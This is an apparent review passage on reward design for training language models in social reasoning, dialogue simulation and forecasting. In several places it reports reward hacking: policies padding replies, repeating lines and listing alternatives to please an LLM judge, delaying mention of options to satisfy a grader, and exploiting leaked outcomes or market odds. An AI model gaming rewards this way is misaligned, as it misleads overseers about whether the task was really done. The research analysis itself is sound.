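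Removing the length score made the 8B model's reasoning about 250% longer and lowered its Hi-ToM accuracy to 62.7%. Removing the structure score lowered accuracy on TactfulToM, a test about white lies, from 50.8% to 45.6%. To test the content score, the researchers had people check each stage of the reasoning on 80 questions. Without that score, the share of correct interpretations fell from 77.5% to 71.3%, a difference of five responses.

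Two apparent copying errors make it hard to rank the three scores. The 4B model trained without the content score is reported to get 44.2% on ToMBench-Hard, the same as the model trained without structure. But its results on the six abilities average 60.6%, higher than the 48.5% of the model trained with the full reward. Using 60.6% would raise its overall average from 65.2% to 67.2%. The 8B model trained without structure has the same detailed ToMBench results as the 4B model in every category. The safest conclusion is that the full reward did better than the answer reward alone at both sizes, by a modest margin on most tests.

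### Process rewards in ZenGen

Wu and colleagues score both the answer and the reasoning of every response. The ZenGen team, who built SoMBench, instead choose the reward according to the task. They train Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters in two stages.

In stage 1, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, and then the team trains it with GRPO. If a question has a stored answer, the reward depends on matching it, and the team keeps only questions that the model answers correctly some of the time. For open-ended questions, an LLM judge gives up to 2 points for each of five belief-related skills, such as separating belief from fact or explaining where a belief came from. The reward also includes a length penalty. Finally, the team trains the model on its own responses that pass checks for correctness, consistency and depth.

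Stage 2 turns to emotions, norms and strategic interaction. The model imitates a teacher with 235 billion parameters, then combines GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model evaluates each token that the policy writes:

$$\tilde A_{i,t} = A_i - \lambda\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}) - \log \pi_T(y_{i,t})\right]$$

$A_i$ is the usual advantage of response $i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$ and $\pi_T(y_{i,t})$ are the probabilities that the policy and the teacher assign to token $t$ of that response, given the text so far. A token's advantage falls if the policy assigns it a higher probability than the teacher does, and rises if the policy assigns it a lower one. The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of this effect.

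Some stage 2 questions still use an answer reward. For questions that need more reasoning, a judge marks the response against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose the list for Ruth has one criterion for the answer "annoyed" and three for the reasoning, all weighted equally. A response that meets the three reasoning criteria but answers "indifferent" earns 0.75, while one that only gets the answer right earns 0.25. The team chose not to set the score to zero when a response gets the facts wrong.

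The trained models improved at every size. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% after stage 1 and to 72.6% after stage 2. The 27B model's rose from 75.5% to 79.1% and then to 79.8%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78.4%. But both stages include imitation, so the process reward's separate contribution is unknown.

During stage 2, the team relied more on distillation for emotions and more on GRPO for negotiation, deception and group dynamics. Emotion scores improved most. Gains in the other three areas were small, and the 32B model's negotiation score fell from 64.4% to 62.4%. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning from stronger models through distillation, though negotiation may be harder to learn. A fairer test would train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same questions, one with an answer reward and the other with a process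 reward.

### Judges inside the reward

In both methods, part of the reward is no longer verifiable. Social-R1 uses GPT-4o for the structure score and a trained model for the content score. When experts chose the better reasoning in 200 pairs, the content model matched their choice in 87.5% of them, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement may be lower later in training, when reward hacking could make overrated responses more common.

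Wu and colleagues gave o3 the correct answer before asking it to write the reference reasoning, which is a form of answer-driven backfilling. Since o3 answers only 59% of ToMBench-Hard correctly by itself, many of the references probably justify an answer it would not have chosen. If Ruth's remark has two reasonable readings, a response with a good argument for the one the reference omits will tend to score poorly.

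### Human order and human understanding

The four stages partly come from a model that psychologists Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge published in 1994 to explain children's social adjustment. It describes a child taking part in a social situation, whereas a policy answering questions about Ruth is an observer. An observer has no obvious reason to always go through the stages in order. Someone might first wonder what Ruth wants, then go back over the conversation for clues.

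A policy can also write the stages in order without using them to reach its answer. It may favour option B from the start, then describe cues, feelings and goals in turn without mentioning an option until the end. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, the untrained 8B model and the model trained only on answers often mentioned options more than five times in the opening stage of their reasoning, while the fully trained model rarely did. They interpret the fully trained model's result as a sign of independent reasoning. But GPT-4o is instructed to penalise early mentions of the options, so these mentions would disappear even if the policy had only learned to delay naming its choice.

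The paper's own example of human-like reasoning illustrates the difficulty. On the question about Isabella's trip, the trained 8B model gave the stored answer, a museum tour. It explained the trip as a compromise between Isabella's tastes and her mother's, though the story doesn't say that Isabella invited her mother. The explanation is orderly, but it reads like a justification for an answer that the story doesn't support.

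Some process rewards measure appearance more directly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, trained a 7B model on emotion tasks with text, sound and video. One part of their reward encourages theory-of-mind vocabulary. Adding it to the other parts raised average accuracy by only about 0.7 points, though its weight was also small, 0.1 compared with 1.0 for a correct answer. *MindPower* (2025), which trains AI agents that act in physical environments, compares their reasoning with a reference using ROUGE, a family of measures of text overlap. A program can compute ROUGE without a judge, but its simplest form would give full marks to "Owen annoyed Ruth" when the reference is "Ruth annoyed Owen". *MindPower* labels each action with the human's or the agent's perspective, which may catch some of these reversals.

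The benchmarks score only the answers, so Social-R1's higher accuracy is the best evidence that it does more than change the style of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues also added irrelevant details to 40 questions that both their 8B model and DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly. The two models then had similar accuracy, while the version trained only on answers did worst of the variants. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and choosing questions that the full model had already answered correctly favours it over the other versions.

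Researchers could get stronger evidence by applying Zhong and colleagues' methods to two models that differ only in whether their reward included the reasoning. If the process reward improves understanding, the model trained with it should do better when a crucial detail of the story changes, and its reasoning should be more useful to an untrained model. Researchers could also change one step in the reasoning, for example by making Ruth indifferent, and let the model continue. If it still answers "annoyed", the written steps probably weren't determining the answer. To test whether the human order of reasoning matters, they could train another model with a different but equally tidy sequence of stages. Equal gains would suggest that the benefit comes from writing organised reasoning of a sensible length, whether or not it follows the human order.

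## Rewards for predicting what a person says next

Recorded conversation supplies its own answers, whereas a question about someone's state of mind needs a careful author and may still have a doubtful answer key. Suppose a transcript shows Ruth saying "Fine, do it your way" and Owen replying "You're annoyed, aren't you?" A developer can hide Owen's reply, show the policy everything before it, and reward it for predicting what he said. Nobody has to write a question or decide what Ruth felt. An eight-turn conversation yields seven such exercises, and the supply is practically unlimited. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to write the user's side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, gathered 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets.

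The hope is that a model has to understand Owen to predict him well. Noticing that Ruth gave way abruptly, and realising that Owen probably noticed too, helps the model expect a question from him rather than thanks. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) argue in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* that accurate prediction must involve implicit reasoning about a speaker's intent, beliefs and social context.

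### One reply among many

Owen might just as naturally have said "Great, thanks" or "Are you upset with me?" The transcript contains only the reply he gave, and a model would almost never earn a reward for matching it word for word. If a model gives each word of a ten-word reply a 30% chance, it will produce the whole reply about six times in a million attempts, so nearly every GRPO group would contain only zero rewards.

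One way around this is to have an LLM judge score how close the policy's reply is in meaning to the real one, so that "Are you upset with me?" earns most of the credit. Another is to use the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to Owen's actual words as the reward. This is the log score, a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities earn the highest average reward over many conversations. But in any single conversation, a good paraphrase earns nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, notes that rewards based on the probability of a reference answer still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

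Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that models learned little when the reward was the plain probability of a long answer, because that probability was too close to zero. With the natural logarithm of the probability as the reward, a one-in-a-million reply still scores 2.3 points higher than a one-in-ten-million reply.

In January 2026, Gandhi and colleagues compared the judge with log-probability as a reward. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short two-person conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk about work, school and leisure. They cut the training conversations at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each reward, both with and without written reasoning before the reply. Training with log-probability and no reasoning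 is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the real replies.

For the judge reward, a copy of the same 3B model compared each of 16 sampled replies with the real one. It gave up to 1 point for similarity of meaning and up to 1 for preserving the real reply's information. Gandhi and colleagues also considered scoring intention and style. But on 50 examples, even scores from a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, compared with over 0.5 for the two criteria they kept.

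### Reasoning as a hidden variable

When the model reasons first, log-probability runs into the problem that Ma and colleagues faced with survey answers: too many chains of reasoning can lead to the same reply. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the real reply and $z$ the reasoning, which the transcript doesn't contain. The probability of the reply is an average over all the thoughts the model might have had:

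$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Instead of computing this average, Gandhi and colleagues maximise a quantity that is never larger than the true log-probability:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Suppose the policy is equally likely to think "Owen has noticed that Ruth is annoyed" or "Owen is glad it's over". Owen's real reply has a probability of 0.02 after the first thought and 0.0002 after the second. The average probability is 0.0101, whose log is −4.6, while the logs average −6.2. The two values are equal only if every thought makes the real reply equally likely, so the lower bound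 favours a policy whose thoughts are consistently helpful for predicting the reply over one whose thoughts are only occasionally very helpful.

To improve the bound, training needs its gradient. Written out, $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum over thoughts of $p_\theta(z \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x,z)$. Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two terms. Replacing $\nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)$ with the equal quantity $p_\theta(z \mid x)\nabla\log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ turns both into averages that the algorithm can estimate from sampled thoughts:

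$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is supervised training that makes Owen's real words more probable given the thought the policy has just written. The second is reinforcement learning on the thought. It makes a thought more probable if the real reply was more likely after it than after the other thoughts in the group, whose average score is the baseline $b$. In the example, the thought that Owen has noticed scores 2.3 above the average and the other scores 2.3 below. The training uses neither a description of good social reasoning nor a judge to read the thoughts.

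### Results of the comparison

Gandhi and colleagues measured the log-probability of real replies in conversations that the models hadn't trained on. They also had two annotators compare each model's reply with the real one in 100 conversations. Without knowing which was which, the annotators chose the more appropriate reply or declared a tie. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about 50% of the time. The third column below is valid only if the log-probabilities are averages per token, which seems likely given their size.

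| Training | Mean log-probability | Typical probability per token | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| Supervised (log-probability, no reasoning) | −1.72 | 17.9% | 47.25% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 1.2% | No wins |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0.004% | No wins |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 28.9% | 49.75% |

Training with the judge made the model worse than no training, even though the judge's scores rose throughout. The model learned to write long replies, confirm details that nobody had questioned, repeat recent lines word for word, and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers added filters and a reward based on length, the model learned other ways to raise its score.

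The scoring rules help explain this. The policy has no access to the real reply, so the safest way to preserve that reply's information is to include everything it might contain. A style score could have penalised replies that no person would give, but the researchers had dropped it because judges measured style badly.

Reasoning made the hacking worse, with the policy's reward reaching about 1.8 out of 2, compared with 1.4 without reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever objective the model trains on. A policy that reasons first can list what the real reply might mention, then write something that covers the whole list. Reasoning may also account for some of the fall to −10.2, because a short human reply is a very unlikely continuation once the policy has written a plan for a long, accommodating speech.

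This failure doesn't show that every judge would fail. The judge was no more capable than the model it was training, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. But a stronger judge may only delay the problem, because the policy would then learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker than the evidence against this judge. Two annotators rating 100 conversations give 200 judgments, so the difference between 49.75% and 47.25% is only five judgments and could easily be chance. The improvement in log-probability looks more substantial, since it makes each token of the real reply about 1.6 times as probable. If the researchers estimated it from single thoughts, the true gain is larger, because the estimate is a lower bound on the real log-probability. But the training curve for this method starts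 at about −2.4, while the untrained model is listed at −3.56, so the figures may not all come from the same prompt or way of averaging.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the same reward on the same Qwen model with other kinds of text. For maths problems with short answers, reasoning gave a mean log-probability of −0.44, compared with −0.69 for supervised training. For long answers, reasoning only matched supervised training, and it shrank from 226 tokens to 5 on mathematical proofs and from 84 to 17 on general requests. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to come with better predictions, which may have started the decline. Everyday replies are short, so results for them may be more like those for the short maths answers. Gandhi and colleagues do not report how much reasoning their model kept.

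Their examples also leave room for doubt. In one, a child describes feeling ill, and the mother's real reply is that she had better take the child to the doctor. The supervised model's reply suggests that the child should go to the doctor, while the reasoning model's reply has the mother call the doctor and stay at home, which is clearly better. In the other, someone's cat has run away. In the reasoning model's reply, the speaker says sorry, then adds that they also have a cat, who is very cute. Gandhi and colleagues call this empathetic, but it might not seem so to someone who has just lost a cat.

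### Written feedback in place of a single score

A judge's score of 0.6 tells the policy very little about what was wrong with a reply. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, published in May, have the judge write an explanation as well. Their method, Ditto, works as follows:

1. The policy writes a draft response to a prompt.
2. An LLM judge scores the draft and writes feedback on it.
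3. The same policy sees the prompt again, this time with the feedback, and writes a refined response, which also receives a score.
4. GRPO compares all the drafts and refined responses for that prompt. It makes the better ones more probable when the policy sees the prompt alone.
5. A second GRPO update compares only the refined responses, so that the policy also gets better at using feedback.

Because of the fourth step, the finished model doesn't need feedback. If a judge's feedback is that the line the policy wrote for Owen was too polite, and a less polite version scores higher, training makes the policy more likely to write the less polite version on its first attempt.

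In one of the training tasks, the policy negotiates as a seller who wants at least $17.30 from a buyer named Samuel. At the first step of training, the feedback was that the seller repeatedly dismissed Samuel and never proposed a workable deal. By step 100, the seller was proposing $15 plus elaborate bonuses, and the feedback was to simplify the structure. The judge's score for the relationship rose from −1 to 1 and its score for progress towards the goal rose from 1 to 3, but the seller still didn't make a sale.

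Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,024 examples from each of ten tasks and compared Ditto with ordinary GRPO on the same data. They usually tested on a sample of 100 examples per task. The first six tasks below have stored answers, and in the other four the model writes dialogue.

| Benchmark | Task | Untrained | GRPO | Ditto | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Track who knows what in a conversation | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
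| Hi-ToM | Answer questions about nested beliefs | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ToMi | Answer false-belief questions | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LifeChoices | Pick the decision a character made in a novel | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mistakes | Pick a student's wrong answer, given the misconception | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| TwinVoice | Pick the reply that fits a person's past messages | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
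| CoSER | Play characters from a novel | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Sotopia | Pursue private goals in a conversation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| MirrorBench | Write a user's turns in a conversation | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| UserLLM | Write a single user message | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Ditto improved on the untrained model by 36% and beat GPT-5.4 on six tasks, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO. Written feedback added the last 5 points. Sun and colleagues say that feedback helps most on generative and multi-turn tasks, but in their results the gain over GRPO averaged 6 points on tasks with stored answers and 3 on tasks that involve writing dialogue. The three largest gains were on TwinVoice, ToMi and LifeChoices, which are graded on accuracy. Perhaps comments on a wrong answer steer the policy towards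 the right one, which puts a correct response into groups that would otherwise have none.

Several of the scores are also easier to raise than their names suggest. FANToM, Hi-ToM and ToMi all failed Zhong and colleagues' shortcut audit, and the model was trained on similar material. Part of UserLLM tests whether a model stays in the role of someone asking a multiple-choice question. A message scores 0 if it contains one or two of the answer options and 1 if it contains none, so a model can score well just by leaving the options out.

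One of the judge's criteria on Sotopia is whether a character keeps its private information secret. Secret-keeping got worse during training under ordinary GRPO, but Ditto, which uses written feedback, largely preserved it. The average score doesn't show this benefit. When a single number combines several criteria, a policy can make up for leaking a secret by doing better on the others, but written feedback can still point out the leak.

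These results seem to contradict Gandhi and colleagues' finding that training with LLM judges ruins a simulator, but the two groups measured different things. Sun and colleagues didn't report the probability of real human replies. GPT-5-nano, the small model used as the judge in training, also graded most of the judged tests, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from it would have done well on those tests too. *OdysSim*, published a month later by many of the same researchers, reports that training with LLM judges leads to reward hacking and that adding programs to detect the hacking can reduce it.

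### Imitation and understanding

A log-probability reward depends on the exact wording of the reply, including its spelling, its length and whether the speaker says "yeah" or "yes". The log-probability is the sum of two parts: how well the policy predicted what Owen would do (challenge Ruth or accept her offer) and how well it predicted his wording, given what he did. If the policy raises its estimate that he would challenge her from 50% to 90%, the reward rises by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If it instead learns only the general style of such conversations, and the probability of each of ten tokens rises from 25% to 30%, the reward rises by 1.82, about three times as much.

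The policy should learn style more quickly than other skills, and further gains then have to come from something else. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the improvement came in the first 100 steps. One would expect this if the model had mostly learned DailyDialog's style, but it doesn't prove that.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, argue that imitating how people write fails to capture what they think. They collected 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews and emails, and trained models to predict how a given person would respond to something new. A judge scored how well the content of each prediction matched the real response. Supervised training lowered the average score from 9.5 to 6.5 out of 100, and the resulting model copied people's tone well but often predicted the opposite opinion. Using the judge's score as the reward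 raised the average to 10.3, or 10.4 with reasoning.

HumanLM, the paper's method, reached 13.2. It has the policy describe the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating, and rewards each description for agreeing with what the person wrote. A different judge did the final scoring, which makes simple reward hacking less likely.

They also had 111 people write their own responses to a Reddit post and rate how similar three simulated versions were to them. HumanLM's version was rated most similar by 41.4% of people, the untrained model's by 30.6%, and that of the model trained directly on the judge's score by 27.9%. Training directly on the judge's score therefore raised that score but not people's ratings, a milder form of what Gandhi and colleagues saw. The comparison didn't include the supervised model, which the judge had scored low, so it doesn't show whether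 people would also rate it poorly.

The disagreement about supervised training may come from differences between the datasets. In DailyDialog, the speakers are anonymous, and most of what a model can learn is how such conversations go. In a comment on a political article, the writer's stance matters most, but few of the words express it. A developer who wants the policy to understand individuals should therefore not rely on log-probability alone.

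Developers can also train a simulator on what people say they were thinking. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use conversations in which users reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's answers. Their simulator learns to write these reasons before it writes the message. Its reasoning is therefore based on people's own accounts, which can be inaccurate. Learning to state a user's unspoken thoughts doesn't improve every kind of prediction, though. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators that learned only from users' messages reproduced users' feedback behaviour slightly better than those that also learned to state an internal evaluation.

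Predicting conversation also seems to teach less about other social tasks than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues trained models on one of five kinds of data each, such as ordinary conversation, social skills or reasoning about mental states. When they tested a model on a kind it hadn't trained on, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of a model trained on that kind. The gap should have been smaller if next-turn prediction taught a general understanding of people. However, these models had only 0.6 billion parameters, and much of the gap may come from differences in format and vocabulary.

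### From simulator to assistant

A perfect simulator of Owen would be a poor assistant for Ruth, because it would say what Owen says even when he is tactless or wrong. The Mistakes benchmark, for example, rewards a model for choosing the wrong answer to a maths problem. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse simulators of users. Their own simulators worked better when they started from a model that had not yet had assistant training.

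Training a model to simulate people isn't completely incompatible with training it to be an assistant. Zhou and colleagues found that making 10% of the training data ordinary assistant material improved the model's fit to such material and made its simulation of people only slightly worse, while larger shares did more harm. But predicting people is a form of literal theory of mind, and an assistant also has to act well on its predictions. Sun and colleagues leave to future work whether what their model learned carries over to tasks that require this.

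There is better evidence that a good simulator can help train a separate assistant by playing the user in practice conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy that practised with a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58% of comparisons with the original assistant. The copy that practised with an ordinary model playing a user won 51%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the first copy's advantage over the second was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, with no significant difference in maths or coding.

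## Rewards for predictions that events or games settle

When a policy is rewarded for predicting Owen's exact words, much of the reward depends on spelling and phrasing. A developer could instead ask, "Will Ruth and Owen submit the report by Friday?" On Friday, a program can look up the answer, which will be yes or no regardless of how the question was worded. Forecasting questions about the news have this form. Records of past experiments also supply fixed answers, because they show which option people chose. Games in which one player secretly works against the rest supply fixed answers too.

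### Building forecasting questions

The easiest source of questions is a prediction market, a site where people bet on whether something will happen. The price of a "yes" bet serves as the crowd's probability, and the site records the outcome. Turtel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the policy news headlines from before that date. The policy reasoned and then stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, so a forecast of 70% earned −0.09 if the event happened and −0.49 if it didn't. A response without a readable probability earned −1, the same as being certain and wrong.

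Markets only cover what people want to bet on. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead generated 5,120 training questions automatically from a news archive frozen at a given date. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and determined what had happened. It never saw the policy's forecasts, so they couldn't influence its answers. But the policy could still learn any consistent mistake the second model made, such as answering "no" whenever an event got little coverage. The reward was the log score, another proper scoring rule.

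Both studies trained on events that were already over, whereas *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on questions that haven't been settled yet. At 8 p.m. each day, its system gives the policy 500 questions that should resolve by the next evening, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The policy has to search the web at least once before it answers. The system stores the searches, the reasoning and the forecast, looks up the outcomes at 8:30 p.m. the next day, and only then computes the rewards and updates the policy. Over five days of observation, the system couldn't find 35.65% of the answers in time. It drops such questions, which leaves about 320 of the 500.

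*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also let the policy search for its own evidence, but on 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. The policy could make up to three web searches, read pages and look up financial data. Its reward was 1 minus the Brier score of its forecast, or 0.55 if it never submitted one. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, so submitting one was always better than submitting nothing.

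### Results against simple baselines

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The question sets differ in difficulty, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Policy | Test questions | Before training | After training | Others on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI o1 0.202, market price 0.151 |
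| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3, 32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3 235B 0.211 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3, 32B | 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3 235B 0.226 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 35B | 265 from Polymarket | Above 0.254 | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5 0.256, market price 0.189 |

The Brier score improved most, by 27%, on questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, and by 19% on the automatically generated questions. Calibration error on the Metaculus questions fell by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained model had been barely better than always predicting 50%, so it could improve a lot just by giving less extreme probabilities. If its probabilities were off by a similar amount at every level of confidence, better calibration accounts for a little over half of the gain on both sets of questions. The rest would come from better distinguishing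 likely events from unlikely ones.

The 0.190 in the first row comes from averaging seven forecasts by a model that had also trained on 100,000 generated questions. The best model trained only on the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199, close to o1's score, and both trained models did much worse than the market.

Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model beat every frontier model they tested, but its margin over Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.002 on 265 questions, too small to mean much. Their scoring rule, where lower is better, gave 0.25 to any question a model declined, so a model that declined every question would have beaten all the models, including theirs. The researchers had made the question set harder by excluding questions on which the crowd was more than 90% sure, but the crowd still scored 0.189. Training had clearer effects on other measures. Calibration error fell from 0.185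 to 0.128, and the model submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days each. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day, though the paper shows this only in charts, without the numbers. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they weren't trained on. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that its 8-billion-parameter forecaster beat many larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 449 Metaculus questions, but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Outcome rewards seem to make small models better forecasters, mostly by bringing them up to the level of larger models that had no such training.

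### Keeping the answer out

A policy can earn the full reward without forecasting if it has already been exposed to the outcome. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The policy's input may contain later information, or the model's pretraining data may have contained the outcome.

The first route can be hard to spot. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in July, such as "Will Ruth resign before the end of the year?" That question can only have resolved by then if she resigned. Nearly every collected question with a distant deadline will therefore have the answer "yes", and a policy can learn to say "yes" whenever the deadline is far off. To avoid this in their test set, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 to look for test questions where the headlines contained something nobody could have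 known at the time. They describe these as extra steps for the test questions, so some of the training questions may still have had the problem.

Letting the policy search the web makes leaks more likely. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites and their copies, remove results dated after the forecast, and have Claude Haiku check what remains for hints of the outcome. But a strict filter can leave the policy with outdated information. One evaluation question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected every page the policy tried to open in the first four turns, and the search results left it with material from 2018 and 2024. Its notes then referred to the 2024 election as if it hadn't happened yet.

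FutureWorld rules out leaks of this kind by asking about tomorrow, but it doesn't block betting sites, so a policy could improve its reward by learning to find the odds and copy them. Tests by Afifi and colleagues suggest that this would improve the reward more than most forecasting skill would. When they hid the market price, frontier models' Brier scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect they measured.

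The second route limits how much data a developer can use. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that if a model already knows how an event turned out, training on that event rewards recall and gives the model no incentive to search or reason. Developers therefore need events from after the end of the model's training data, and the newest models have the fewest of these. Lee and colleagues suggest adding invented histories. In their example, a rocket launch that succeeded fails in the invented version, and fictional news articles lead up to the failure. A policy that relied on memory would then be wrong. They present this as an idea to test, and it would mean rewarding the policy for predicting events that a language model made up.

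Leakage matters for training because a policy will learn to exploit it. It also makes published scores hard to trust. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that leakage takes so many forms that claims of human-level forecasting need more rigorous tests.

### Extreme forecasts and lucky ones

Standard GRPO pushed many forecasts towards 0% or 100% in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, where 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many of those were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the policy produced an answer that described this as improbable and gave a probability of 0.000. When the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the policy's output began to mix Chinese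 with English and include nonsense. The researchers then penalised foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations. With these penalties and a larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

Extreme forecasts are justified when an event is almost certain, but repeating the same questions during training can produce unjustified ones, even with a well-behaved algorithm. This is because a policy that has memorized a question's outcome scores best by answering 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they showed the policy each question only once, in date order.

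A harder problem is that a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. In the question about Iran, the meeting didn't take place. The policy had put the probability of the meeting at 20%, so its Brier score was 0.04, and the training reward would have been 0.96 out of 1 for reasoning that was two years out of date. If the other forecasts in its GRPO group had been higher, training would have made every step of this reasoning more probable, including the mistake about the election.

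In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live Polymarket questions. They checked by hand for overstated evidence, faulty logic and probabilities that moved without a reason. Attempts with these errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. With only 30 questions, accuracy may have depended more on which ones were easy than on how well the models reasoned. But the finding fits the argument by Lee and colleagues that it is nearly impossible to solve a maths problem correctly without sound steps, whereas a forecaster can often be right just by naming a number near 0% or 100%.

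Chai and colleagues ignore the outcome during training, so they don't have to wait for the event. Their policy stops from time to time to summarize its evidence, its current probability and the questions still open. Another language model, GLM-5.2, scores each stretch of work on criteria such as whether the searches were relevant and whether each change of probability followed from the evidence. The reward is the average of these scores, between 0 and 1, but it drops to −1 if the policy invents a fact or distorts the summary.

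On 126 Polymarket questions, the Brier score fell from 0.221 for the untrained model to 0.193 with the summaries, to 0.162 after training on examples to imitate, and to 0.147 after reinforcement learning with PPO. The human benchmark was 0.134. With GRPO, the final score was only 0.160. Rewarding the reasoning therefore contributed at most a fifth of the improvement on this test, though on a second benchmark it lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151. The main comparison includes no version of the model trained on outcomes, so it can't show whether rewarding reasoning works better than rewarding outcomes. The method also uses an LLM judge, which forecasting was supposed to make unnecessary.

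Lee and colleagues discuss the less drastic option of using the market price as part of the reward. If the price was 60% and the event happened, 60% may be closer to the true chance than the recorded outcome of 100%. This matters most for rare events such as presidential elections, where there are few similar cases to average over. In earlier work, Halawi and colleagues counted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct when the price was 60% and the event happened, which let the policy move slightly from the price towards the outcome. A policy that learns from prices alone can't be expected to do better than the market.

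### How many of the questions are about people

All of these datasets are about events in general, and only some of their questions depend on people's choices. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 40% of the questions are about politics, 34% are about cryptocurrency and finance, and the rest are about weather, technology and other subjects. Most political questions depend on what officials, candidates or voters decide. If a third of the last group does too, a rough estimate of the share that depends on people's choices is just under half. This estimate excludes prices, which also result from people's choices, but from so many at once that understanding any one trader would hardly help to predict them.

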